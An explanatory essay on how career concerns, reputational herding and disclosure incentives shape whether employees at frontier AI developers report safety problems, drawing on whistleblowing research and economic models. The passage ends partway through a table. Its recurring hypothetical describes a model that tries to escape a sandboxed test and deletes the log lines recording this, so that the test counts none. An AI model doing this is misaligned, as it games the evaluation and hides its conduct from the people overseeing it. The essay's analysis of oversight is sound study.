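# How career incentives at AI developers shape the reporting of safety problems

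## What does an employee weigh before reporting a safety problem?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build weapons, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run it. Outsiders see little of this work. The employees who write the tests and maintain the safeguards are often the first to learn that a model misbehaves, that a test was weak or that a safeguard failed.

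A safety report is an employee's statement to a manager, a company channel, a regulator or the public that a model, test or safeguard has a problem that could cause harm. Whether an employee makes one depends partly on career incentives, meaning how the report will affect her pay, reputation and next job. Scholars have studied the same choice in other industries for decades, mostly as whistleblowing. In *Organizational Dissidence*, Near and Miceli built an early model of it around the decisions of people who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing and the reactions of those in authority over them.

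### The route of a finding

Suppose that a week before a release, an evaluator at a frontier developer rechecks a safety test that the new model passed. The test gives the model a programming task on a sealed-off computer, and a script counts its escape attempts from a log file. The script counted none, but in the raw records she finds several runs in which the model tried to escape and then deleted the matching lines from the log. Such a case is plausible, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cautions that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

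The employee has a private signal, which is evidence that only she has seen. It becomes useful to the company only through escalation, which means passing a safety report up to someone with the authority to act on it. She would normally start with her team lead, who can rerun the test. The team lead can take the report to the head of safety, who can advise against the release, and the head of safety can take it to the executives, who can delay the release.

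Above that point, the arrangements differ between companies. For Anthropic's periodic risk reports, internal experts write a draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release, and they send the decision and the internal criticism to the board and to a separate oversight trust. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), compliance staff can pass a safety concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that makes recommendations on safeguards) or to a safety committee of the board. OpenAI's leaders can override the advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that the company end that power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that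 lets staff request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

The evaluator could still go outside the company, to regulators or the public. In California she could call the Attorney General's hotline, which OpenAI names to its staff as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. She could also talk to a journalist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns assessments done inside a developer, recommends escalating serious findings in a similar order, first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body, and then, in exceptional cases, to the government.

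Everyone between the evaluator and the board also has a career to consider and faces a similar choice. If the evaluator and the three people above her each had an 80 percent chance of passing the finding on, it would reach the board about 41 percent of the time.

### Four kinds of report

The same finding can turn into quite different acts, depending on what happens to it.

If the evaluator tells her team lead that the score is invalid and the test needs rerunning, she is making a routine escalation without accusing anyone. OpenAI tells its staff that safety concerns often belong in ordinary discussions like this one, because judging them takes a lot of context.

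Suppose instead that the team lead agrees the pass is false and orders her to leave it in the release documents. She can now make a formal complaint alleging that someone broke a rule. At OpenAI, an intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, and a credible allegation of one normally leads to an investigation, with documents and interviews. A safety concern without an allegation of misconduct gets a lighter review, in which compliance staff ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

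Or suppose the executives read her finding, accept it, and release the model anyway because they trust the other safeguards. Nobody has hidden anything, and perhaps nobody has broken a rule. If she objects, her objection is internal dissent, meaning open disagreement inside the company with a safety judgement or with a decision to train or release a model. OpenAI asks employees in this position to consider whether the decision was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This guidance is fair but incomplete, because a well-debated decision can still be wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the process will not find the error.

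The remaining kind is disclosure outside the company, to a government body or to the public. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, treat these two audiences separately because an employee can show a regulator trade secrets that she could not lawfully give to a newspaper. Dissent can also become public. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a story about doubts inside both companies. The law covers some of these cases poorly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

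### The choice as an inequality

The evaluator's decision can be set out in one line. She reports if

D × H + R > c + p × L

The left side is what she gains by reporting, where D is the increase in the chance that the problem gets fixed, H is how much she values the fix, and R is any reward. The right side is her effort and risk, where c is the effort of reporting, p is the chance of a penalty, and L is the size of that penalty.

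D measures the difference that her own report makes. If two colleagues have read the same logs and she expects one of them to speak up, D shrinks, even though the problem is just as bad. H is her own valuation of the harm, which may be far below what strangers would suffer. The penalty includes retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, exclusion from work or loss of pay as punishment for a report, as well as milder consequences, such as a manager's lower opinion of her. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Every term is her estimate at the moment of choosing, so an exaggerated fear of dismissal silences her just as a justified one does.

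If D is 0.1, H is $500,000, R is zero, c is $5,000, p is 0.05 and L is $1 million, the left side is $50,000. The right side is $5,000 plus $50,000, or $55,000, so she stays silent.

These figures are illustrative and deliberately close together. Measured values for AI developers are not yet available, though AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, has invited employees of six developers to take a survey and has promised a report. The example shows that a one-in-twenty chance of a penalty can be enough to silence an employee who values fixing the problem at half a million dollars. If the flaw threatened other people with $100 million of harm, her report would be worth $10 million to them on average, but she would stay silent because she expects to lose $5,000 more than she gains by reporting.

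The main remedies each work on a different term. The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others where they were.

| Remedy | Term it moves | Starting value | She reports once the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | p, chance of a penalty | 0.05 | below 0.045 |
| Pay for reporting | R, reward | $0 | above $5,000 |
| Legal protection | L, size of the penalty | $1 million | below $900,000 |
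| A better decision process | D, rise in the chance of a fix | 0.10 | above 0.11 |

The table leaves out effort because, with these numbers, a simpler reporting form would not be enough. Even if reporting took no effort, the two sides would only be equal.

In practice, a remedy usually changes more than one term. Anonymity might cut the evaluator's p to 0.02, which would lower the right side to $25,000. But if nobody can ask her about the logs, D might also fall to 0.04. The left side would then be only $20,000, so she would again stay silent.

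Rewards need a similar correction, because R has to be the expected reward and few people who report receive one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. At those odds, a possible $2 million award has an expected value of about $3,800, which is less than the evaluator's gap. This is a rough estimate, since an insider with good evidence has a better chance than the average tipster.

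Formal economic models have much the same structure. In Iwasaki's (2025) model, an employee can first report inside the company, at a personal cost, which makes a planned crime less profitable. If the company goes ahead anyway, she can report to a regulator, at a further personal cost but with a chance of a reward. She also suffers from the harm to society, which corresponds to H here. Ferrara and Ripepi (2025) add the employer's decision whether to retaliate. In their equilibrium, the employee reports only when she has seen wrongdoing and the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of retaliation, and the employer refrains from retaliating only if the report makes wrongdoing seem likely enough. So p depends on how convincing the evidence looks, which is a problem for the evaluator, who has only a few odd log files and a week to explain them.

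For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 whistleblowing cases from public lists of notable ones, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They found a moral motive in at least 87 percent of the cases and a financial one in 27 percent. Doubt that anyone would act on the report was a reason not to speak up in 40 to 83 percent (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 percent had their careers harmed.

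With p at 0.6 and everything else unchanged, the hypothetical evaluator would speak only if she valued the fix at more than $6 million. Some people evidently do care that much, or they misjudge the danger, or they are too angry to calculate. At least a third of the sample seem to have held a grudge. But it would be a mistake to apply the 0.6 to an employee who tells her team lead about a bad log file. The sample is small, leans towards famous cases, and contains only people who spoke, so it cannot show how often fear kept others quiet.

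One pattern in it fits the inequality well. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it. An employee whose managers ignore her learns that D is low for internal reports. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak monitoring of models during testing, and the executives did not act on the warning. Reporting outside may raise D, but it usually raises p as well. If the evaluator thought that going to a regulator would raise both D and p to 0.3, she would be comparing $150,000 with $305,000.

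### Silence without a calculation

An employee can also stay silent without weighing anything. The evaluator might never have opened the raw records because the model had passed. She might have seen the missing log lines and taken them for a software fault. Or she might have understood what had happened but not known whom to tell while her team lead was on holiday.

If reporting carried no penalty, employees who had stayed silent out of fear would speak up, but those who had not recognised the problem or did not know where to report it would still say nothing. Bonuses and legal protection do little for this second group, who need training, better tests or a named person to contact.

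This sort of ignorance seems common among AI employees, though the evidence comes from interviews rather than counts. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on conversations with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Wilson and colleagues quote another insider who knew of no government channel and assumed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. In both cases, incentives help keep people ignorant. Asking where to report can look like the start of a report, so people avoid asking and stay uninformed.

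### The cost of too many reports

More reports are not necessarily better for a developer, because somebody has to check each one. In the week before a release, that person is probably busy with other checks. A false alarm can delay a sound model or, worse, take up time a colleague would have spent on a real fault.

Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift the tens of thousands of tips it receives each year. The agency's whistleblower awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and Debevoise offers closer scrutiny of claims as one possible explanation. Beri and Baker also cite a warning from economic theory that if false reports succeed too often, companies will expect punishment whether or not they obey the rules, and so have less reason to obey. Inside a developer, false reports would probably do their damage through D. A safety lead who has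 investigated nine false alarms will give less time to the tenth report, and an evaluator who knows this has another reason not to share her log files.

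## Why would concern for one's reputation lead someone to hide a bad result?

An employee can lose pay over a bad result even if nobody wants to punish her for reporting it, because her managers and future employers may take the result as a sign that she is less able than they thought and offer her less. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way people's present behaviour is affected by wanting current and future employers to think well of their ability. This kind of loss is part of L in the evaluator's inequality.

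### How one result changes a person's pay

The economist Bengt Holmström built the standard model of career concerns in 1982, and a journal reprinted it as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In the model, an employee's output each year is the sum of three quantities:

output = ability + effort + noise

An employee's ability stays the same from year to year, but nobody, including her, knows exactly what it is. She chooses her effort, which employers cannot see. Her output also depends on noise, meaning good or bad luck. No contract ties her pay to her output, but employers compete for her, so at the start of each year they offer what they expect her to produce. This year's result changes that expectation and therefore next year's offer.

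To learn from a result, employers first subtract the effort they expect from someone in her position. The remainder, z, is ability plus luck. They then average it with m, their old estimate of her ability:

new estimate = (h × m + k × z) / (h + k)

Here h is the precision of the old estimate and k is the precision of a single result. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisy result has a low k and changes the estimate little. Each result adds k to h, because employers now know more about her. If the precision starts at h₁, the nth result gets a weight of k / (h₁ + n × k).

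Suppose the starting estimate and a single result are equally precise. The weight is then 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for the first result, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. If her first result is $100,000 worse than it otherwise would have been, her pay the next year falls by $50,000. The same shortfall in year ten costs her about $9,000. In this model, a bad result reduces pay most for employees at the start of their careers.

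The gap is smaller over a whole career, because the first result counts for less as later ones are added. In a thirty-year career with one result a year, and ignoring interest, a shortfall in the first result costs about $300,000 in total and one in the tenth costs about $107,000. In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, Heinsalu (2018) corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that Holmström's results stayed qualitatively the same.

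The assumption of fixed ability matters more. Holmström also considered ability that drifts over time, so that employers never stop learning about a person. If the variance of the yearly drift is a tenth of the variance of the noise, the weight employers put on each new result settles at about 27 percent. AI research changes quickly, so an employer may learn little from how well someone handled the methods of five years ago. Senior staff may still have about half as much at stake in each new result as a newcomer.

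The way employers update their estimates of an employee also gives her a reason to avoid tests of her work. Before a result arrives, the possible good and bad surprises balance out, so employers' new estimate will on average equal their current one. A test therefore makes her future pay riskier without raising it on average, and if she dislikes risk, she would prefer not to run it. The evaluator who never opened the raw records might have been careless, or she might have been avoiding this risk.

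In Holmström's model, employers see every result, and an employee can improve their opinion of her only by working harder. The evaluator with the altered logs can also keep them to herself.

### What others infer from silence

Whether hiding a bad result protects a researcher's reputation depends on what others infer from her silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that under certain conditions it offers no protection. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can withhold any of the data about his product but cannot falsify them, and a buyer who can tell when something is being withheld. The buyer assumes that the missing data are as bad as they could be, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

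Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 show their grades. Employers would guess an average of 2.9 for the others, so everyone above 2.9 gains by showing theirs. The guess for the remaining students then falls to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 want to show theirs too. This continues until nobody has a reason to hide, because the best student still hiding a grade is always above the average of that group and gains by showing it.

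If everyone at a release meeting knows that a dangerous-capability test has finished, and the evaluator will not show the score, the executives should assume the score is terrible, so she gains nothing by hiding it.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, a point Smith attributes to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and disclosing it costs 0.1. Everyone below 0.2 then stays silent. Someone at exactly 0.2 gains nothing by disclosing, because they would have 0.1 left after the cost, and others already assume an average of 0.1 for the silent group. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. Disclosure paperwork can therefore keep bad results hidden, even if it was introduced with good intentions.

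A bad result can also stay hidden because the audience has limited attention. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a release summary has room for five test results out of fifty. The executives can work out that the other 45 are no better than the weakest of the five, but they cannot tell whether any of them is disastrous.

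### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Milgrom also noted that the buyer may not know how much data the salesman has, but he left this problem open. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that a manager with no news cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell him from a manager who is withholding bad news.

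The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose again that a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the employee has evidence of it with probability q. She wants others to think well of the project, so she reveals results above some cutoff, v*, and hides the rest. At the cutoff she is indifferent between revealing and hiding, so v* must equal the quality others infer when she is silent.

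Silence can come from two groups. Projects without evidence make up a share of 1 − q and have an average quality of 1/2. Projects with a hidden result make up a share of q × v* and have an average quality of v*/2. So

v* = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × v* × v*/2] / [(1 − q) + q × v*]

and solving for v* gives

v* = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance that she has evidence (q) | She hides results below (v*) | Share of all projects with a hidden result | Share of silent employees who are hiding one |
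|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Compulsory testing raises q, the probability that evidence exists, which shrinks the range of results an employee can hide. She can hide any result below 0.41 when evidence exists half the time, but only results below 0.24 when it exists 90% of the time.

However, the worst results stay hidden the longest. A project with a quality of 0.1 is hidden in all of the first three rows of the table. The number of hidden results also barely changes between the first row and the third, because more testing gives people more results to hide. Most of the benefit comes when an employee is almost certain to have a result and can no longer plausibly claim to have none. A developer might therefore gain more from an automatic register that lists every test as it starts than from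 a moderate increase in testing. Executives who saw a blank entry in the register would know that someone has a result and is not sharing it.

The evaluator is at the other extreme, because her colleagues know that the model passed its test but have no reason to think she went back to the raw records. If they put the chance that she did at one in twenty, v* is 0.49, and her silence barely lowers their opinion of the model. Unravelling therefore does almost nothing to stop her from hiding the most valuable kind of private signal, which is evidence that nobody asked her to collect.

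Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, found that higher penalties for concealment lead to less disclosure over a wide range of cases. In his model, a seller whom investigators catch hiding information pays damages in proportion to what the buyer overpaid. A seller at the cutoff between disclosing and hiding has hardly overcharged anyone, so the damages do not affect his choice. But because buyers expect some compensation, they will pay a silent seller more than they would without damages, which makes silence more attractive.

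This result probably does not carry over to an employee of an AI developer, because it depends on the deceived party receiving the money. When a company dismisses someone for hiding a test result, the colleagues who relied on her receive nothing, and she loses just as much in a borderline case as in a flagrant one. Such a penalty should encourage disclosure if the company has some chance of finding out.

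The ability to hide failures can also change which projects people take on. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) compares a safe project worth 4 with a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability and so is worth 3 on average. Suppose observers expect an employee to choose the safe project, so they assume a result of 4 when she reports nothing. If she secretly takes the gamble, she can show them a 6 and hide a 0. If she has evidence of the outcome half the time, they will value her work at 4.5 on average rather than 4, so she has a reason to take the gamble.

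Observers can work this out too, so they stop expecting her to choose the safe project. She ends up choosing the gamble, and her reputation averages 3. She would have been better off if she had never been able to hide anything. Someone at an AI developer might face a similar choice between a dull safeguard that works reliably and an impressive one that sometimes fails completely.

### Standing by an earlier judgement

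Some results are awkward because they contradict what the employee has already told people. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. More able managers receive more accurate information. At first, observers see a bold departure from expectations as a sign of good information, so managers exaggerate what they have learned. Later, a large change of course would show that their earlier decisions were wrong, so they stick to them even when new evidence goes against them.

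In Holmström's model, newcomers have the most to lose from a bad result, but in Prendergast and Stole's, older managers have a record to defend. In the same company, a new hire may hide the failure of her first project while her manager ignores evidence against a safeguard he approved two years ago. If her colleagues have already made a judgement, she may agree with them against her own evidence because disagreement would look like poor judgement. This is called reputational herding.

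Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, showed that a change of mind can also improve an expert's reputation. In her model, the expert reports twice on the same question before the truth comes out. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose half of all evaluators are able and half are mediocre, and each reports twice on whether a safeguard works. Able evaluators are right 80 percent of the time on the first check and 90 percent on the second. Mediocre ones guess on the first check and are right 55 percent of the time on the second.

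If everyone reports honestly, able evaluators contradict themselves 26 percent of the time and mediocre ones 50 percent. Before the truth is known, a change of mind therefore lowers the chance that the evaluator is able from 50 to 34 percent. Once the truth is known, her reputation depends on both reports.

| Her two reports | Chance that she is able |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 72% |
| Wrong, then right | 40% |
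| Right, then wrong | 26% |
| Wrong both times | 8% |

Suppose an evaluator's second check contradicts her first. If she is mediocre, she can expect a reputation of about 34 percent if she admits this and about 37 percent if she repeats her first report, because there is a fair chance that the first report was right and she would then look excellent. An able evaluator trusts her second check more, and she can expect 35 percent if she admits the contradiction but only 28 percent if she repeats her first report. So the people who refuse to correct themselves are mostly mediocre, and an employer who understands this should think better of people who correct themselves.

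Li finds that employers value corrections when able people improve faster than mediocre ones between reports, and when mistakes do so much damage that employers pay a large premium for a top reputation. The release of a frontier model seems to meet the second condition. But if mediocre people improve faster, even able people repeat their first answer, and the second report becomes worthless.

If a company asks an evaluator only for a final report, she has no earlier statement to defend, but the company loses whatever she knew at the start. Asking at the end for both her initial and final views does not recover that information, because she can simply give her latest view twice. Li finds that a single final report is better when the decision depends mainly on which answer is more likely, and that an early report followed by a final one is better when the decision requires a very precise estimate.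 A developer making a simple decision on whether to release might therefore do better not to ask its evaluators for an early verdict.

Some people hide a failure until they can admit it without standing out. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep failing projects alive to protect their reputations. When a public shock forces a few projects to close regardless of who runs them, many other managers close theirs at the same time, because observers can no longer tell who failed. A well-publicised safety failure at several AI developers could likewise lead people to disclose similar problems they had been hiding.

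### People whose job is to find faults

The employee discussed so far looks good when her project looks good. A red-teamer, whose job is to attack an AI model and find its faults, instead looks good when she finds a serious one, so hiding it would mean giving up the credit. Holmström allowed for such cases, concluding that career motives can help or harm an employer depending on how well the employee's interest in her reputation fits the firm's interest in its returns.

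A red-teamer also has reasons to report selectively. In the example with q at 0.5, a project's builder hides results below 0.41. A red-teamer who has the same chance of having evidence, but wants the project to look unsafe, would hide reassuring results, those above 0.59. Early in her career, she also has the motive that Prendergast and Stole describe for exaggerating her findings. The danger is greatest when nobody has time to check them, as in the week before a release. If a colleague can rerun her attack in an hour, an inflated claim will soon damage the reputation she was trying to build.

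A developer can make use of opposing motives. Ben-Porath and colleagues add to their model a challenger who gains when observers think badly of the employee's project. If only the challenger has evidence, the employee chooses projects that are too safe, because observers will see only her failures. If she and the challenger are equally likely to have evidence, she chooses the best project.

The same balance reveals more bad results. Suppose the builder and the red-teamer each have evidence half the time, independently of each other. Observers then learn nothing from silence, so they assume a quality of 0.5. The builder now hides everything below 0.5 instead of 0.41, but the red-teamer reveals every result below 0.5 that she has. Half of the bad results therefore come out, whereas the builder alone would reveal none below 0.41. This works only if the red-teamer can see as much as the builder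 can and does not depend on the builder for her next promotion.

Builders can also gain from a reputation for candour. Dye and Anne Beyer studied managers who want investors to think them forthcoming. Dye told Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, that they had expected such a manager to disclose more of his bad news than one who did not care about that reputation, but the full pattern proved more complicated. Smith notes that managers often do disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study which found that standard disclosure models cannot explain how often they forecast it. Managers may also disclose bad news because they fear lawsuits. The simple models therefore probably overstate how much people hide, at least where they face scrutiny from investors and courts.

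Nobody seems to have tested these theories on the staff of AI developers, so applying them to particular jobs is inference. The people whose reputations depend most on a project probably include the leader of a training run, the engineer who built a safeguard and the product manager who promised a launch date. A safety researcher known for one alignment technique (a method for making a model behave as its developers intend) belongs in this group too, despite her job title. Red-teamers and security staff who look for vulnerabilities are closer to the opposite case. So are the internal experts who criticise Anthropic's draft risk reports, if their managers reward good criticism.

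For other people, a bad result can help or hurt their reputation. A head of safety may get credit both for releases that go ahead on time and for dangerous ones that she stops, but colleagues notice a delay at once and may never learn that it prevented an accident. For the evaluator, the effect depends largely on who wrote the script that counted the escape attempts. Finding a mistake in a colleague's script makes her look sharp and the colleague look somewhat worse, but if she wrote the script herself, she has to report her own mistake along with the model's behaviour.

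These incentives also depend on who can see the work. In Holmström's model, all employers observe the same output, but much of the work at an AI developer is confidential. A red-teamer who finds a serious flaw in an unreleased model may be unable to tell her next employer about it, so her reward depends largely on her current manager. If that manager is responsible for the release date, she may have as much reason to stay quiet as the person who built the model.

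## Why do people who privately see a danger go along with the group?

Reviewers at an AI developer often hear their colleagues' verdicts on a model before giving their own. An evaluator who would report a danger if she were the only reviewer may say nothing after two colleagues call the model safe. She may fear that disagreeing will make her look incompetent or biased. She may also decide that her colleagues are probably right, or expect one of them to raise the problem.

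People can also agree without anyone hiding a concern. Devenow and Welch (1996) point out that investors who all buy the same stock may simply have received the same information. Similarly, ten reviewers who read the same convincing test report will probably agree about it.

### When disagreement looks like poor judgement

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the standard model of reputational herding. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Able managers have real information about the investment and the others have only noise, but nobody knows who is able, including the managers themselves. Employers judge both managers by their choices and by how the investment turns out. The key assumption is that able managers see related evidence, or "observe a piece of the same truth" (Moreno de Barreda, *Reputational Herding*, lecture slides, 2011).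 If the two managers disagree, employers therefore suspect that at least one of them is not able.

Suppose the evaluator and a colleague review the same model, and each is able with probability 1/2. Two able reviewers always reach the same finding. If either of them is not able, they agree only half the time, by luck. Both are able a quarter of the time, so

chance that they agree = 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8

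and they disagree with probability 3/8. The evaluator is able and disagrees with her colleague only when he is not able (probability 1/4) and the coin falls the wrong way (1/2), which makes 1/8 in all. If the others in the meeting believe that both reviewers speak truthfully, and nobody yet knows whether the model is safe, their estimate that she is able becomes

after a disagreement: (1/8) / (3/8) = 0.33

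after an agreement: (1/4 + 1/8) / (5/8) = 0.60

The estimate of her started at 0.50, so it falls by 0.17 if she disagrees and rises by 0.10 if she agrees. Her disagreement also lowers the estimate of her colleague to 0.33, which gives him a reason to discourage it.

Turning out to be right may not be enough for her to recover. Suppose that able reviewers are right 80 percent of the time and that the truth eventually comes out. The others would then estimate the chance that she is able as follows.

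| | She was right | She was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed with her colleague | 65% | 46% |
| She disagreed with him | 53% | 13% |

A mistake she makes alone badly damages her reputation, but one she shares with her colleague hardly hurts it, because able people sometimes make the same mistake. When her finding contradicts his, the two cancel out, and she thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Her expected reputation is then 33 percent if she reports her finding and 56 percent if she repeats his. If she had further evidence that the others did not know about, she would have to be about 88 percent sure of the danger before disagreeing became better for her reputation.

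The others can also work out that she would have agreed whatever she had found. Once they do, they learn nothing from her agreement, and their estimate of her stays at 0.50. Herding therefore does not improve her reputation on average. But stopping is risky for her, because the others would probably take a disagreement as a real contrary finding and lower their estimate of her. The company therefore pays for two reviews but gets the information from only one.

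Scharfstein and Stein thought this result depended on able people seeing related evidence. In a comment on their article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding usually occurs without that assumption. The exception is when people start out with no view either way. Suppose able reviewers are still right 80 percent of the time but make their mistakes independently, and everyone starts out 60 percent confident that the model is safe. The colleague calls it safe and the evaluator finds a danger. Their findings cancel, so she is back at 60 percent. A reviewer who proves right now has a 62 percent chance of being able, and one who proves wrong has a 29 percent chance. On average, she can expect others to put her chance of being able at 48 percent if she calls the model safe and 42 percent if she calls it dangerous.

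With these numbers, if everyone arrives more than 65 percent confident that the model is safe, even the first colleague to speak does best to call it safe, whatever he found. That could easily happen at a release meeting, since a model has usually passed earlier tests by then. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that herding is certain to begin if enough reviewers speak in turn.

In all these examples, a reviewer can only state her conclusion, whereas the evaluator who found the altered logs can show her colleagues the files and let them check. Reputational herding is therefore probably strongest on matters of judgement, such as whether a model's evasive answers amount to deception, where a reviewer has little to offer except her opinion.

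### Following people who may be right

An employee may also follow her colleagues even if she doesn't care what they think of her. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently showed how this can happen among people who want only to make the right choice. This behavior is known as an informational cascade.

Suppose each reviewer's evidence points to the truth 70 percent of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The first two reviewers call the model safe. The third finds a danger, but the two earlier findings outweigh hers, so she concludes that the model is probably safe and honestly says so. The fourth knows that she would have called it safe whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He has the same two findings to weigh against his own, so he also calls the model safe, even if he finds a danger too.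 A hundred reviewers could agree in this way based on only two people's evidence.

If each reviewer's own finding is right 70 percent of the time, the first two are both right 49 percent of the time and both wrong 9 percent of the time. When they agree, everyone after them follows. When they disagree, the next two start afresh, provided that a reviewer whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own finding. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 9 / (49 + 9), or about 16 percent, however many people join it. If 25 reviewers instead wrote down their findings separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

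*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives an example with 100 investors, 80 of whom are pessimistic about an investment. If the first few to decide are optimists, many of the pessimists may follow them and invest. Together the investors had enough information to stay out, but none of them could see all of it.

Cascades and reputational herding need different remedies. A reviewer in a cascade believes that the model is probably safe, so she would give the same verdict anonymously or with a guarantee against retaliation. She needs to see her colleagues' evidence as well as their verdicts, or to record her own finding before she hears theirs. A reviewer who is protecting her reputation may privately think the model is dangerous, and anonymity could lead her to say so.

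A cascade does no harm when there are only two reviewers, because the second knows both findings, but reputational herding can suppress a useful finding even then. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that career motives sometimes help, since a reviewer who wants to look capable may reveal a finding that a disinterested one would have set aside for the group's view.

### Pleasing a manager and avoiding the look of bias

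An employee who knows what her manager thinks can conform before any colleague has spoken. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers whose managers judge them by comparing their findings with the managers' own. This is a reasonable way to check that someone has done the work when nobody can measure its quality directly. But a worker who has some idea of her manager's opinion will adjust her findings towards it.

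Suppose the evaluator's tests suggest a 20 percent chance that a model will try to escape its controls in normal use, but she has heard her team lead put the chance at 2 percent. If her bonus depends on how close she comes to his view, she might report 10 percent. He may then take her report as partial confirmation of his estimate, even though she moved her figure toward his. If she didn't know his view, her own finding would be her best guess at it, and she would report 20 percent. A manager who keeps his opinion to himself therefore gets better information. Prendergast also found that a company may do better to weaken the link between pay and the manager's assessment. Its workers would then be more candid but have less reason to work hard at finding things out.

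Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, explained why an adviser might hold back a true warning even though she wants the decision-maker to choose well. She worries that he will think her biased and ignore her next time. To see how this works, suppose the head of safety thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the evaluator is an alarmist who warns about every model. If she is not an alarmist, she warns only about dangerous ones, which make up a fifth of the total. When she gives a warning, the chance that she is an alarmist rises to

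0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

If she calls the model safe, his suspicion that she is an alarmist falls to zero. If she warns him and a later accident proves her right, his suspicion only returns to 30 percent, because an alarmist would have given the same warning. If he heeds her warning and no accident follows, he may keep thinking she probably exaggerated.

This example leaves out her reputation for competence, which would suffer if she called a model safe and it then caused harm. Her motive for silence is partly good, since she wants to save her influence for a more important decision. Morris showed that if the later decisions are important enough, the adviser's present advice carries no information. The incentive is reversed for someone whom colleagues suspect of the opposite bias. A product manager who seems to care only about the launch date could gain credibility by criticising the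 model, perhaps even when he thinks it is sound.

### When several people know about the problem

In the examples so far, the evaluator worries about how others will judge her. If several colleagues have seen the same fault, each may also stay silent because someone else could report it. Diekmann (1985) called this the volunteer's dilemma. One report is enough to get the fault fixed, which benefits everyone, but only those who report bear the burden of reporting.

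If just one person knew, she would report whenever the benefit to her exceeded the cost. With several people, nobody can be sure what the others will do. If they are all in the same position and cannot coordinate, each ends up staying silent with a probability s that makes reporting and silence equally attractive. For N people with a benefit b and a cost c, this means

c = b × s^(N − 1), so s = (c / b)^(1 / (N − 1))

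The term s^(N − 1) is the chance that everyone else stays silent, the only case in which one person's report makes a difference. The chance that nobody reports is s^N. The table shows the results when the cost of reporting is a tenth of the benefit.

| People who know | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
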